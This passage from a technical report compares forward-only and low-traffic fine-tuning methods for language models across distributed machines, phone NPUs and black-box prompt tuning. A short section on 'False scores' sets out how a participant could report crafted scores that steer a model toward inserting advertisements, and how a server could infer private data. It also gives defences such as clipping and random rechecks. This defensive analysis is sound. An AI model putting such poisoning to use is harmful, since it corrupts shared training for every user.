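SeedFlood needs no server. Each machine sends its seed and slope to its neighbours, which apply the update and forward the message once. After enough relays, every machine has every update. In gossip averaging, the usual alternative, neighbours repeatedly average their weights, so one machine's contribution becomes weaker with each relay. Averaged weights also can't be sent as a seed, because no practical search could find a seed that reproduces them.

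Kim and colleagues tuned OPT-1.3B on 16 machines connected in a ring. Over the whole run, each link carried 400 KB with SeedFlood and 526 GB with full-weight gossip and backpropagation. Sending 526 GB at 100 megabits per second would take half a day. SeedFlood's accuracy was about 4% lower than the gossip baseline's on OPT-1.3B and 1.1% lower on Qwen3-1.7B. At this model size, SeedFlood needed 3 to 5 times as many steps as backpropagation with LoRA to reach the same loss.

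As the ring grew to 128 machines, SeedFlood stayed stable or improved, while the gossip methods got worse and eventually fell behind it. However, a ring is especially bad for gossip, since the farthest machine in a ring of 128 is 64 relays away. Machines on the internet can usually all reach one server, which could average their adapters exactly. The comparison therefore shows an advantage over gossip, but not over backpropagation in general.

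Delay is a bigger problem than traffic on such a network. At 50 milliseconds per relay, an update takes 3.2 seconds to cross the ring of 128, so 5,000 updates spend more than four hours in transit. Kim and colleagues suggest letting messages travel only part of the way before the next update starts, and report that moderate delays do little harm.

### Sending weights rarely instead

Backpropagation doesn't have to exchange gradients at every step. DiLoCo, a method that researchers at Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, lets each machine train by itself for hundreds of steps. The machines then average the changes in their weights and apply the average with momentum. The same schedule could work with LoRA adapters. For a 7-billion-parameter model and an exchange every 500 steps, one machine's upload would be:

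| What the machine sends | Size of one exchange | Average per step |
|---|---|---|
| Full gradient, every step | 14 GB | 14 GB |
| Full weight changes, every 500 steps | 14 GB | 28 MB |
| LoRA adapter with 20 million parameters, every 500 steps | 40 MB | 80 KB |

With adapters, the average is less than the 105 KB a machine must receive for each EGGROLL update with a million perturbations. A two-point run needs less traffic than a LoRA run, but the difference hardly matters. Sixteen machines that each send one 4-byte slope per step for 20,000 steps produce 1.3 MB in total. A LoRA run of 625 steps with two exchanges uploads 80 MB per machine, which takes about 6 seconds at 100 megabits per second. But the two-point run has to wait for the network 20,000 times, which adds more than half an hour if each wait lasts a tenth of a second.

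In the closest measured comparison, by Kim and colleagues, the backpropagation baseline with the least traffic trained part of each LoRA adapter, compressed its messages and sent 9.4 MB per link. It scored 2 to 3 points below SeedFlood, but it too relied on gossip in a ring. Low traffic alone is therefore a weak reason to give up backpropagation. Exchanging only seeds and scores makes more sense when the machines can't run a backward pass, or when they spend most of their time generating answers for a reward function to score.

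### False scores

A participant can report scores that it never measured. With plain averaging, one enormous score can ruin the model, so the server has to clip the scores or convert them to ranks. EGGROLL's three-valued results limit the damage automatically, because a false result has no more weight than a measured one.

Clipping doesn't stop a participant who reports plausible scores for a different goal, such as how well each perturbed model inserts an advertisement. Each score then pulls the model slightly towards that goal. Suppose every noise entry is +1 or −1, and 1% of the 524,288 pairs have false scores chosen to raise the same weight. The false results add about 5,200 to that weight's total, while random variation among the honest results has a standard deviation of about 720. A small group could therefore reliably move a few chosen weights, though its influence would be much weaker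 if it targeted billions.

When the data are public, another machine can easily check a score by regenerating the perturbation, repeating the test and comparing the results, with some tolerance for rounding. If the server rechecks a random 1% of scores, a participant who falsifies 300 of them has only a 5% chance of escaping detection. When the data are private, nobody else can repeat the test, so the server can only look for scores that differ suspiciously from the rest.

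### What the scores reveal about private data

A slope is a measurement of the private data, and anyone who knows the seed and the weights knows exactly what was measured. One slope reveals far less than a full gradient. The 200 slopes a FedKSeed device returns each round contain at most 800 bytes of information, too little to reproduce a long document.

The server can still use the returned slopes to confirm a guess about a device's data. FedKSeed processes one example per step, and the returned list lets the server reconstruct the device's weights at each step. If the server suspects that a device holds a certain letter, it can compute the slope for that letter and look for the same number in the list. A match to several digits would be strong evidence. Larger batches make this test harder, since the server would have to guess every example in the batch. Added noise or coarser scores also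 make it harder, and a packed EGGROLL result reveals at most 1.6 bits per pair. Cryptographic methods that show the server only the sum over many devices would hide individual slopes, but they would also prevent it from checking individual scores for fraud.

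## Fine-tuning on phones and neural processing units

Many phones contain a neural processing unit (NPU), a low-power accelerator for the matrix multiplications in a forward pass. Training on the phone would let a model learn from the owner's messages without sending them to a server. Forward-only fine-tuning seems well suited to this because an NPU already runs almost everything a MeZO step needs. Recent work has also run backpropagation on phones, including on NPUs sold for inference.

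### Limits of the silicon and limits of the software

Developers usually program an NPU through the vendor's compiler, which turns a model into a fixed graph before the phone runs it. The graph lists the operations in order and sets the size of every input, so shorter texts need padding. If texts average 343 tokens and the graph expects 512, a third of the computation goes to padding. Changing weights built into the graph requires recompiling it, and the supported operations normally cover only forward passes. Many NPUs are also fastest with integer arithmetic, which rounds small weight changes to zero.

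Phones also have limited memory. *MobileFineTuner* (2025) reports 4 to 16 GB for current phones, and an app gets only part of that. Geyko, Mosbach and Brinkmann (2026) found in *Fine-Tuning a 3B-Parameter LLM on a Smartphone* that iOS on the 12 GB iPhone 17 Pro stops an app when the app uses about 6 GB.

The missing backward operations are mostly a software problem. With checkpointed LoRA, the only backward product involving a frozen matrix turns the slopes for a layer's outputs into slopes for its inputs. For example, if the matrix has rows (2, 1) and (0, 3), the forward pass turns the input (1, 2) into (4, 6), and the backward pass turns the output slopes (1, 0) into the input slopes (2, 1). Both products use the same four matrix entries and the same number of multiplications.

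Quantized storage makes the backward product harder to program. The weights that share a scale usually lie along a layer's input dimension, so the forward pass can sum the products in a group and apply the scale once. The backward pass sums across groups, where each weight has a different scale, so it needs its own kernel.

Geyko and colleagues checked eleven runtimes in August 2026 for a fast version of that kernel. Only ExecuTorch, a runtime for phones and other small devices, had a working one, which its developers had added the month before. Apple's MLX contained one that no code called and that gave wrong results. After Geyko and colleagues repaired it, a complete training run on the phone's GPU was 1.47 times as fast and used a third less energy.

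*First-Order LoRA Training with Phone NPUs* (Zheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence for NPUs. It adds the missing backward product for Qualcomm's Hexagon NPU. For 8-bit weights, its kernel swaps the roles of weights and activations in the matrix unit, so it needs no second, transposed copy of the model. The kernel reached up to 17 trillion FLOP per second on a OnePlus 15.

Some of the limits came from the hardware. The matrix unit returns 16-bit floating-point numbers, so very small gradients round to zero and values above 65,504 overflow. Zheng and colleagues multiply each row of gradients by a power of two before the matrix multiplication, divide the result by the same number afterwards, and retry any row that still overflows. They also have to load the weights in pieces through 8 MB of on-chip memory. No workaround eliminates the heat that training generates, and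 a chip limited to integer arithmetic would be harder to train on.

### A forward-only step as an ordinary inference graph

Forward-only tuning avoids the backward product altogether, but the weights still have to change between runs of a compiled graph. The solution is to tune LoRA adapters and treat them as inputs, like the text. One two-point step then runs as follows:

1. Before compilation, declare the adapter matrices as inputs of the graph and leave the large weights fixed.
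2. On the phone's ordinary processor (the CPU), generate z from a seed and prepare two sets of adapters, one shifted by +εz and one by −εz.
3. Put each training example into the batch twice, and pair each copy with one set of adapters.
4. Run the graph once and compute the two losses from its outputs.
5. On the CPU, calculate the slope, regenerate z, update the adapters and pass them to the next run.

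If the adapter's first matrix A stays fixed and only the second, B, changes, a layer computes

y₊ = Wx₊ + (B + εZ)Ax₊ and y₋ = Wx₋ + (B − εZ)Ax₋

where Z is the part of z that belongs to B. The inputs x₊ and x₋ differ after the first adapted layer, so the arithmetic doubles, but the chip can load W once for both copies.

The time saved by merging two runs depends on the length of the text. On the older of their two phones, Zheng and colleagues timed a backward kernel for one layer at 0.80 milliseconds for 64 tokens, 1.96 for 429 and 8.22 for 2,048. If forward kernels behave similarly, merging two runs of 64 tokens saves over a third of the time, while merging two of 429 saves less than a tenth.

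Step 4 should compute the losses in 32 bits, because adjacent 16-bit floating-point numbers near 0.85 are about 0.0005 apart, which is too coarse to compare two nearly equal losses.

*MobiZO* (Gao, Ziashahabi and colleagues, 2024) presents a fine-tuning framework built around running such perturbations in parallel on inference engines, including ExecuTorch. An earlier version of the paper, *Enabling Resource-Efficient On-Device Fine-Tuning of LLMs Using Only Inference Engines*, calls the technique parallelized randomized gradient estimation (P-RGE).

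Tan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Training Specialist LLMs on Your Phone*, use an even smaller set of trainable numbers. Their system, MobileSpec, changes the input of each layer instead of adding an adapter beside it:

y = W(x + R(δ ⊙ Rᵀx))

W is the frozen 4-bit matrix, R is a fixed rotation that a server computes once from W, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. The layer rotates its input, rescales each coordinate by a small trained percentage δ, and rotates the change back. Only δ differs between tasks, and for Llama-3.1-8B it has 1.25 million entries and takes up 5 MB. The integer codes never change, which avoids the rounding problems of updating quantized weights. However, the model needs about 9% more memory and takes 11 to 15% longer to generate each token.

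### Forward-only runs on phones

An early demonstration, *PocketLLM* (2024), fine-tuned language models on an OPPO Reno 6 phone using derivative-free optimization. RoBERTa-large took about 4 GB of memory and OPT-1.3B about 6.5 GB. OPT-1.3B's weights take 5.2 GB in 32 bits, so the run probably didn't use quantization.

*FwdLLM* (2023) spreads fine-tuning over many phones. Each phone tests perturbations of small adapters on its own data, and the server requests more until the phones' estimates agree closely enough. More perturbations are needed as the model improves, because the estimates disagree more. *FwdLLM* reports training times of 0.2 to 0.8 hours, compared with 10.9 to 97.9 hours for full-model tuning, which has to move far more data between phones and server. It also reports tuning a 4-bit LLaMA model within 10 minutes on a group of ordinary smartphones working together. One phone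 with one user's data would take much longer.

Tan and colleagues provide the most detailed test on a single phone. They tuned a 4-bit Llama-3.1-8B on an iPhone 16 Pro for one user of LaMP, a personalization benchmark. The task was to tag films as that user would. The model takes up 5.5 GB, slightly more than iOS allowed the app, so the program loaded layers from flash storage as needed. It kept 2.1 GB in memory, with a peak of 3.5 GB.

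The run made 20 updates in 10.4 hours, or one every 31 minutes. With the published settings, each update scores 30 perturbed models on up to 64 records, which takes up to 1,920 forward passes at about a second each. Loading layers took only 14 seconds per update, so the program must have sent many passes through each layer before replacing it. The loss on held-out records fell from 0.85 to 0.19. The tuned model answered 8 of 15 test questions correctly and the original answered 5, but this difference is too small to conclude much about accuracy.

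MobileSpec also learned from task outcomes, for which backpropagation cannot compute an exact gradient. Before training, a 2-billion-parameter agent that operates Android apps succeeded in 6 to 23% of attempts at five chosen tasks. After training, it succeeded in 89 to 100% of attempts at three of them and 64 to 69% at the other two. These experiments used data-centre GPUs. Each task took 960 attempts of up to 30 actions, so a phone that needed 10 seconds per action could take 80 hours per task.

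### Backpropagation on the same class of device

Apple researchers fit backpropagation into a similar amount of memory. *Memory-Efficient Backpropagation for Fine-Tuning LLMs on Resource-Constrained Mobile Devices* (2025) introduces MeBP, which combines LoRA with checkpointing and loads weights only when needed. On an iPhone 15 Pro Max, it tuned models of 0.5 to 4 billion parameters in less than 1 GB, with sequences of 256 tokens. In server simulations on Wikipedia text, zeroth-order methods needed 10 to 100 times as many steps as MeBP. Improved variants converged faster than the basic one but still ended with a higher loss than MeBP.

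MeBP's phone measurements cover only single steps, as Geyko and colleagues point out. The same is true of MeSP, a later method that reduces memory use further. Park, Hong and colleagues (2026) report in *Memory-Efficient Structured Backpropagation for On-Device LLM Fine-Tuning* that MeSP cuts peak memory for Qwen2.5-0.5B from 361 MB to 136 MB.

Park and colleagues also measured a cosine similarity of 0.001 between MeZO's gradient estimate and the true gradient, where 1 is perfect alignment. That is about what theory predicts for one random direction among a million weights, so it isn't evidence of a new defect.

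Geyko and colleagues used an iPhone 17 Pro to train rank-8 adapters on SmolLM3-3B, a 4-bit model with 3 billion parameters. Training took 4.1 GB of memory with sequences of up to 1,024 tokens. The complete run, three passes over a user's 405 product reviews, took 1.74 hours, or about 5 seconds per step, and used 47% of a battery charge.

They also trained film-tagging adapters on the phone for 100 users, taking a median of 3 minutes each. Accuracy over all questions rose from 36.6% to 48.6%, compared with 48.8% for adapters trained on a server. The average gain per user was only 2.7 points, because users with long histories gained the most and supplied many of the questions.

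The 3 minutes and the 10.4 hours of the forward-only run come from the same type of task, but they aren't directly comparable because Tan and colleagues used an older phone and a model almost three times as large. Comparing the amount of computation avoids both differences. For a user with 64 records, three passes with backpropagation process 192 records, while the forward-only run processed up to 38,400. Even if the forward-only run needed only a third of the computation per record, it did up to 67 times as much work.

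Zheng and colleagues compared MeZO with backpropagation on film tagging across many users, with the same adapters and data. Backpropagation ran on the phones' NPUs, with the CPU handling the adapters and optimizer. MeZO ran on a desktop GPU, and the table gives its best result over several learning rates. Accuracies are in percent:

| Model | No tuning | MeZO | Backpropagation, phone | Backpropagation, desktop GPU | Hours on phone |
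|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | 31.8 | 37.9 | 59.0 | 58.0–59.0 | 3.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 32.2 | 34.8 | 61.1 | 61.1–61.3 | 5.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 36.9 | 37.0 | 57.5 | 57.7–58.2 | 9.1 |

Most of the MeZO runs stopped at 5,000 steps, a quarter of the number Malladi and colleagues used, but doubling that to 10,000 didn't help on the smallest model. The result is weaker evidence about forward-only methods with larger populations. In server tests, MobileSpec's adapters for individual users beat LoRA with backpropagation on two personalization tasks, one of which was film tagging.

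The NPU system uses far more memory than MeBP, partly because Zheng and colleagues keep the weights in 8 and 16 bits. For Qwen3.5-4B, the training program peaked at about 4.5 GB and the weights on the NPU took another 4.7 GB, so it needs a phone with 16 GB of memory. With 4-bit weights, they found that the adapter gradient differed from the full-precision one by 98%. But this measurement compares the gradients of two different models, and the model they used has recurrent layers, which carry an error forward to every later token. Geyko and colleagues trained useful adapters on a 4-bit model without such layers.

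An NPU isn't necessarily the fastest processor for training on a phone. Zheng and colleagues processed 73 tokens per second with Llama-3.2-3B on the NPU of a OnePlus 13T with an external cooler. The iPhone's GPU, which also has matrix units, sustained 83 to 89 tokens per second on another 3-billion-parameter model without a cooler, though with smaller adapters.

GPU results depend heavily on the phone and the software. *An Edge-First Generalized LLM LoRA Fine-Tuning Framework for Heterogeneous GPUs* describes a LoRA trainer for several brands of phone GPU. When Zheng and colleagues ran that project's software on their phones' GPUs, it processed only 4 to 5 useful tokens per second and repeatedly lost contact with the GPU.

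*Orion* (2026) programs Apple's NPU, the Neural Engine, to both train and run language models, according to *Apple Neural Engine* (2026), a study of the chip.

Another option is to run the backward pass on a server. *MobiLLM* (2025) keeps the frozen model on the device and trains a small side network remotely. Its tests used an Nvidia Xavier board and laptops rather than phones. The device has to send activations to the server, and Geyko and colleagues note that others may be able to reconstruct the private text from them.

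### Which method is faster at equal memory

Backpropagation is faster at equal memory when the phone has a working backward kernel and the loss is differentiable. Checkpointing removes most of MeZO's memory advantage on phones too, although Katti and colleagues call MeZO a strong candidate for on-device tuning. In the iPhone runs by Geyko and colleagues, the stored checkpoints took only about 0.3 GB of the 4.1 GB peak.

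The time then depends on the number of steps. With the repaired kernel, the backward pass, including recomputation, takes 1.8 to 2.2 times as long as the forward pass. A two-point run can therefore take about 1.5 times as many steps as backpropagation before it becomes slower, which matches the FLOP count. Even with the old, slow kernel, it could take only 2.2 to 2.7 times as many.

Forward-only tuning is easier to justify on a phone whose NPU supports only forward passes. On the OnePlus 13T, Zheng and colleagues measured 251 seconds per batch for optimized backpropagation on the CPU, and 62 seconds when the NPU did the multiplications by frozen weights in both the forward and backward passes. Two forward passes over the same 3,431 tokens require 49 trillion FLOP for those multiplications. At the measured NPU speed of 4.65 trillion FLOP per second for a forward-pass multiplication, the multiplications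 would take 10.5 seconds, not counting any other work.

In this ideal case, a two-point run could take 24 times as many steps as CPU backpropagation in the same time, which is within the range of 10 to 100 times reported for MeBP's baselines. Against backpropagation with NPU support, it could take only six times as many. Forward-only tuning can therefore be competitive where the vendor's software blocks the backward product, but the advantage shrinks once someone writes a kernel for it.

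### Time, battery and heat for a one-billion-parameter model

Suppose a user has 400 records of 400 tokens each, and backpropagation makes three passes over them, one record per step. That takes 1,200 steps and 480,000 tokens. Geyko and colleagues measured about 0.011 seconds and 0.04 joules per token for 3 billion parameters. Dividing both by three gives an estimate for 1 billion on the same iPhone, whose battery holds 55.6 kJ:

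| Method | Updates | Time | Battery charges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation, checkpointed LoRA | 1,200 | 30 minutes | 0.1 |
| Two-point, 10 times as many steps | 12,000 | 3.3 hours | 0.8 |
| Two-point, 100 times as many steps | 120,000 | 33 hours | 7.7 |
| Population of 30, with 64 records each | 20 | 5.3 hours | 1.2 |

The last row uses the number of updates from MobileSpec's iPhone run. All four times are probably somewhat too low, because the hardware runs small models less efficiently. On the OnePlus 13T, a model with a fifth of the parameters trained only about three times as fast. Interpolating between the 0.8- and 2-billion-parameter models gives about 140 tokens per second for this phone, or nearly an hour for the backpropagation run. If the phone draws the 13.5 watts that Zheng and colleagues measured on its successor, the run would use about 46 kJ, roughly two thirds of the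 energy in a 5,000 mAh battery.

Heat determines the speed of any run longer than a few minutes. The iPhone slowed to about half its initial speed, mostly within minutes, and its power draw settled at about 4 watts above idle. The estimates in the table include this slowdown. Pausing after each step or training in bursts let the phone cool, but every such schedule completed less work per hour than continuous training.

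The OnePlus 15 didn't settle in the same way. Without a cooler, it reached Android's "severe" heat level after about 18 minutes. Zheng and colleagues then had the program pause whenever the phone got too warm, which kept the battery below 39 °C but cut the speed to 53% of a cooled run's. At that speed, the hour of backpropagation would take nearly two hours. Even with a cooler, the processor's median temperature during one full overnight update was 100 °C.

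Charging overnight solves the battery problem, although the iPhone ran 5 to 10% slower when plugged in. On that phone, iOS doesn't let an app train on the GPU in the background, so the app has to stay open with the screen on all night.

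## Tuning prompts when only the model's outputs are available

The methods so far run on machines that hold the model. Someone who uses a model through a company's interface can't change its weights, but can still change the input. Prompt tuning searches for an input that makes the unchanged model do a task better, again using only forward passes.

### Four levels of access

The available methods depend on what the interface accepts and returns:

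| Access | What the user can change | How the user can score an attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Text out only | The wording of the prompt | By checking or grading the answer |
| Text with token probabilities | The wording of the prompt | Also by the probability of the correct answer |
| Input vectors in place of words | A soft prompt | By either of these, if the server returns probabilities |
| The weights | Everything | By any loss or reward |

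Token probabilities make each query more informative, because they show improvements too small to change the answer.

A soft prompt is a list of vectors placed before the text. They enter the first layer like the vectors of ordinary tokens, but don't have to match any word. Unlike wording, they can change by arbitrarily small amounts, so numerical optimizers can tune them.

Providers of closed models increasingly offer only text. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, supports neither token probabilities ("logprobs") nor custom sampling settings. Evidence on other models comes mostly from users. The forum post *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models* reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash return no probabilities, although Gemini 2.5 Flash did. In *GPT-5.1/5.2*, another user got probabilities from OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 with reasoning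 switched off. A request posted in *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?* returns the 20 most likely tokens at each position from GPT-4.1 nano, an older model.

Input vectors are mainly an option for people who run their own server. vLLM's *prompt embeds* documentation describes a switch that lets the inference engine accept them, and AWS's *Prompt embeddings on Neuron* describes the same feature on Amazon's accelerators. NVIDIA's *Prompt Embeddings* guide lists access to the model's embedding layer, the table that turns tokens into vectors, as a prerequisite. People who can turn this feature on usually also have the weights, so they can choose any method in this report.

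Some providers also sell managed fine-tuning, in which they change a model's weights for a customer but don't hand the weights over. OpenAI is closing its self-serve version. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations* page, even active customers won't be able to start new jobs from 6 January 2027, though existing tuned models will keep running until OpenAI retires their base models. Tessl, a software vendor, wrote that Google still offered managed fine-tuning for Gemini and that Amazon still offered it for Claude.

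### Black-Box Tuning

Sun, Shao and colleagues (2022), in *Black-Box Tuning for Language-Model-as-a-Service*, proposed tuning a soft prompt without gradients. They imagined a service that accepts vectors and returns token probabilities. Their prompt for RoBERTa-large had 50 vectors of 1,024 numbers, or 51,200 numbers in total, which is too many for most gradient-free optimizers. They therefore searched only 500 numbers, z, and looked for

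z* = the z that minimizes L(f(Az + p₀; X), Y)

Here X is the batch of training texts, Y the correct labels, f the model and L the loss. The starting prompt p₀ consists of the vectors of randomly chosen tokens. A is a fixed 51,200 × 500 random matrix that turns each z into a change to the whole prompt. The method relies on earlier evidence that tuning a few hundred numbers, mapped onto a pretrained model's parameters by such a matrix, can achieve much of what full tuning does.

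The optimizer is CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy), which ESSA also uses. It learns the shape of the distribution from which it draws its candidates. One round runs as follows:

1. Draw 20 candidates around the current best guess m, using a step length σ and a covariance matrix C, which records how much each pair of numbers should vary together.
2. Query the model with each candidate and rank the candidates by loss.
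3. Move m towards the better ones.
4. Stretch C along the directions in which the better candidates lay.
5. Lengthen σ if recent moves of m kept pointing the same way, and shorten it if they cancelled out.

If the loss forms a long, narrow valley, the successful candidates lie mostly along it, so C becomes elongated and later candidates follow the valley. The matrix C has 250,000 entries when tuning 500 numbers, but would have 2.6 billion when tuning the full prompt.

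The standard budget was 8,000 queries, or 400 rounds. I doubt CMA-ES learned much about the shape in that time. With its default settings, one round replaces about 0.004% of C in 500 dimensions, so a run replaces less than 2%. It probably worked mostly as an ordinary evolution strategy that adjusts its own step length. In the ESSA experiments on adapters, too, a plain evolution strategy did slightly better than CMA-ES.

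Each query included the whole training set, which had only 16 examples per class. The same prompt always produced the same loss, so CMA-ES could rank candidates without sampling noise. On SST-2, the film-review task, accuracy rose from 79.8% with a hand-written prompt to 89.6%. A run took about 10 minutes on one consumer GPU, or 6 minutes with an inference runtime.

Sun and colleagues report that Black-Box Tuning averaged 83.9 over seven tasks, compared with 78.9 for full tuning with backpropagation. That result depends on a better starting prompt for the three tasks that compare two sentences. They had already trained this prompt on a large public dataset of the same kind. Without it, Black-Box Tuning averaged 73.0. That was still higher than the 63.5 average for soft prompts tuned with Adam from an ordinary start, perhaps because Adam overfitted the few training examples.

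### BBTv2 and better subspaces

Sun, He and colleagues (2022), in *BBTv2*, removed the need for a pretrained prompt by adding soft prompts to every layer instead of only the first. RoBERTa-large has 24 layers, so there are 24 sets of 500 numbers. The program gives each layer its own CMA-ES optimizer and improves the layers in turn, with the same total of 8,000 queries. Scores are accuracies in percent, except on MRPC, a paraphrase task scored by F1, which balances missed paraphrases against false alarms:

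| Task | Hand-written prompt | Black-Box Tuning | BBTv2 | Backpropagation, all weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 79.8 | 89.6 | 90.3 | 85.4 |
| AG's News (news topics) | 77.0 | 81.5 | 85.3 | 86.4 |
| DBPedia (14 topics) | 41.3 | 80.0 | 93.6 | 98.0 |
| MRPC (paraphrase) | 67.4 | 61.6 | 77.0 | 77.4 |
| SNLI (inference) | 31.1 | 46.6 | 57.3 | 54.6 |
| Average of all seven tasks | 62.6 | 71.9 | 79.0 | 78.9 |

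BBTv2 and full tuning have nearly equal average scores. But with so few training examples, the scores on MRPC and SNLI varied by several points between training sets, and full tuning usually gains more from additional data. BBTv2 would also need a different optimizer for larger datasets, because each query could then include only part of the data, which would make the loss noisy. All the tests were on classification and similar tasks, not on writing longer answers.

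The paper's results are stronger than its argument for treating the layers separately. Because each layer adds its output to a running sum, the paper concludes that the layers' prompts are independent problems, but a change in an early layer also changes the input to every later one. Improving one layer at a time can still work, as it does in many problems whose parts interact.

The second change is to the scale of the random matrix A. The original matrix worked for RoBERTa, but with BERT and BART, which are of similar size, the prompts reached 100% accuracy on the SST-2 training examples while accuracy on new examples hardly improved. If the entries of A and z have standard deviations σ_A and σ_z, those of Az have a standard deviation of √500 × σ_A × σ_z. BBTv2 sets σ_A so that this standard deviation is proportional to the spread of the model's own vectors.

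In *Black-box Prompt Tuning with Subspace Learning*, Zheng, Tan and colleagues (2023) learn the subspace from similar tasks instead of drawing it at random. They assume that good prompts for related tasks lie close to a common subspace, so their method first needs a collection of such tasks.

BBTv2 requires more access than Black-Box Tuning. A server option for input vectors covers only the first layer, so the server would need special code to insert vectors into the other layers.

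### Searching over wording

With text-only access, the user has to search over sentences, which can't be changed by small random amounts as numbers can. Current methods have a language model write the candidates. For example, EvoPrompt evolves a population of prompts, and MIPROv2 searches for a good combination of instructions and worked examples.

Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, also let the language model read what went wrong. A failed attempt at a program may score 0, but the compiler's error message explains why it failed. GEPA (Genetic-Pareto) runs as follows:

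1. Divide the training examples into a feedback set and a validation set, and score the starting prompt on the validation set.
2. Choose a parent from the pool of prompts.
3. Run it on a few feedback examples, and record the model's reasoning, its answers, the scores and any messages from the checker.
4. Show this record to a language model and ask it to revise the instructions.
5. Run the revised prompt on the same examples. If it scores higher than its parent, add it to the pool and score it on the whole validation set.
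6. Go back to step 2 until the budget runs out, then return the prompt with the best average validation score.

Step 2 sometimes chooses a prompt other than the best one, because a weaker prompt may contain a useful instruction that the best one lacks. Suppose prompt A solves validation questions 1 and 2, prompt B solves only question 3, and prompt C solves only question 1. GEPA drops C because A does at least as well on every question. It then chooses A with a probability of two thirds and B with one third, in proportion to the number of questions each leads on. On four tasks, this rule gained 12.4 points on average, compared with 6.1 for always revising the best prompt.

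Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO, the reinforcement-learning method, on Qwen3-8B. Each attempt runs the whole system on one example and may involve several calls to the model. GRPO made 24,000 attempts per task. Scores are in percent:

| Task | No tuning | GRPO | GEPA | Attempts with GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (multi-step questions) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
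| HoVer (checking claims) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
| PUPA (protecting private data) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
| AIME-2025 (competition mathematics) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |

GEPA outperforms GRPO on five of the six tasks with far fewer attempts. The claimed reduction of up to 35 times counts only the 678 attempts GEPA took to find its best IFBench prompt, but nobody could have known that prompt was the best until the search ended. Counting all attempts, GEPA used between a third and a thirteenth as many as GRPO. GRPO also gained just one point on HotpotQA after 24,000 attempts, which suggests that its settings suited the task poorly, although tuning all the weights instead of LoRA adapters gave a similar result.

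On GPT-4.1 Mini, a closed model, GEPA raised the average score from 53.0% to 65.2%, while MIPROv2 reached 58.7%. A prompt tuned entirely on Qwen3-8B raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average to 62.0%, so a prompt's wording can carry over to another model. A soft prompt cannot, because its vectors have meaning only for the model it was tuned on.

GEPA uses most of its attempts for validation, which only helps to choose between prompts. *Explore More, Validate Less* (2026) cuts the number of full validations from 30 to 20, and the best result came from one of its variants in seven of ten combinations of model and dataset. *AdaGEPA* (2026) chooses which examples the language model sees before it revises a prompt, since a small random selection may include many that the prompt already solves. *Batching the Reflective Optimization Loop* (2026) tests several revisions at once because GEPA's sequential loop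 can take hours.

A validation set that is too small can overstate a prompt's accuracy. On 100 questions, a prompt with a true accuracy of 80% scores between 76% and 84% about two thirds of the time, so the highest-scoring of 30 equally good prompts can look several points better than it is. Measuring the real gain requires a separate test set.

### What one run costs

A GEPA run might make 100 revisions, testing the prompt on 3 examples before and after each one, and run 30 validations on 110 questions each. The tests take 600 attempts and the validations 3,300, for a total of 3,900, which is close to GEPA's average in the table. If each attempt is one query with 1,000 input tokens and 700 output tokens, and each revision is one query with 5,000 input tokens and 1,500 output tokens, the run uses 4,000 queries, 4.4 million input tokens and 2.9 million output tokens.

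The *Changelog* lists GPT-6.1 Sol, a mid-priced model, at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, so the run would cost about $38. Using the much cheaper GPT-6 Luna for the attempts and Sol only for the revisions would reduce this to about $4. Reasoning can raise these costs considerably, because providers bill it as output. At 5,000 output tokens per attempt, the run on Sol would cost about $205.

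Time may matter more than money. For each revision, the model answers with the parent prompt, the prompt is rewritten, and the model answers again with the new prompt. These steps run one after another, so at 45 seconds per step, 100 revisions take almost four hours, even if the model answers all three examples at once.

Each of Black-Box Tuning's 8,000 queries contains the whole training set. On SST-2, that is 32 reviews of up to 47 tokens, each with 50 soft-prompt vectors, so a run processes up to 25 million tokens. The published upload of 6 KB per query appears to count only the text and the 500 numbers in z, which assumes that the server stores A and builds the prompt. vLLM instead requires a vector for every token. For a model with vectors of 4,096 16-bit numbers, the run would upload up to about 200 GB, so the optimizer should run on or near the server.

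Unlike changed weights, a tuned prompt also adds tokens, and therefore cost, to every later query. An extra 1,000 tokens of instructions on GPT-6.1 Sol cost $2,000 over a million queries, or about $100 if the provider can reuse its cached copy each time.

### What a prompt can't change

Prompt tuning does not change the model, so anyone who queries it without the prompt gets the original behaviour. The provider's training and filters still apply to queries that include the prompt.

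The gain depends on what the model can already do with better instructions. In *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026), GEPA raised a DeepSeek model's score on MATH-500 from 85.2% to 90.8%. The new prompt mainly told the model to give only the final answer in the expected format, which turned near misses into exact matches. The model hardly needed to get better at mathematics. The same explanation fits the results on AIME, where GRPO gained 10.7 points and GEPA 4.7, but one benchmark with 30 problems can't establish it.

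A prompt can still supply information that the model lacks. Agrawal and colleagues had GPT-4o write programs for AMD's neural processing units. Relevant passages from technical manuals were available while GEPA revised the prompt. A single resulting prompt raised average use of the chip's vector hardware from 4% to 27%. Revising the prompt works for knowledge that fits into instructions, but less well for a skill that takes thousands of examples to learn.

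The provider sees every query, including the training examples. In the run above, it receives each validation question 30 times. OpenAI's *Changelog* states that automatic checks on GPT-6 Astra's agent work can stop a conversation for review. A user with private data could search for a prompt on a local model and send only the finished prompt to the provider, though the gain would be somewhat smaller.

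The provider can also change or withdraw the model. OpenAI updated the model behind its "chat-latest" name in both October and November 2026, and even small changes in how a model responds to instructions can matter. When Agrawal and colleagues reversed GEPA's goal, GEPA added irrelevant trivia to a prompt, which cut GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on AIME from 76% to 10%, mostly because the model copied the answer template instead of filling it in. A tuned prompt therefore needs retesting whenever the model changes, and the user may not be able to go back to the old model.

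## Who can modify an open-weight model, and with what hardware

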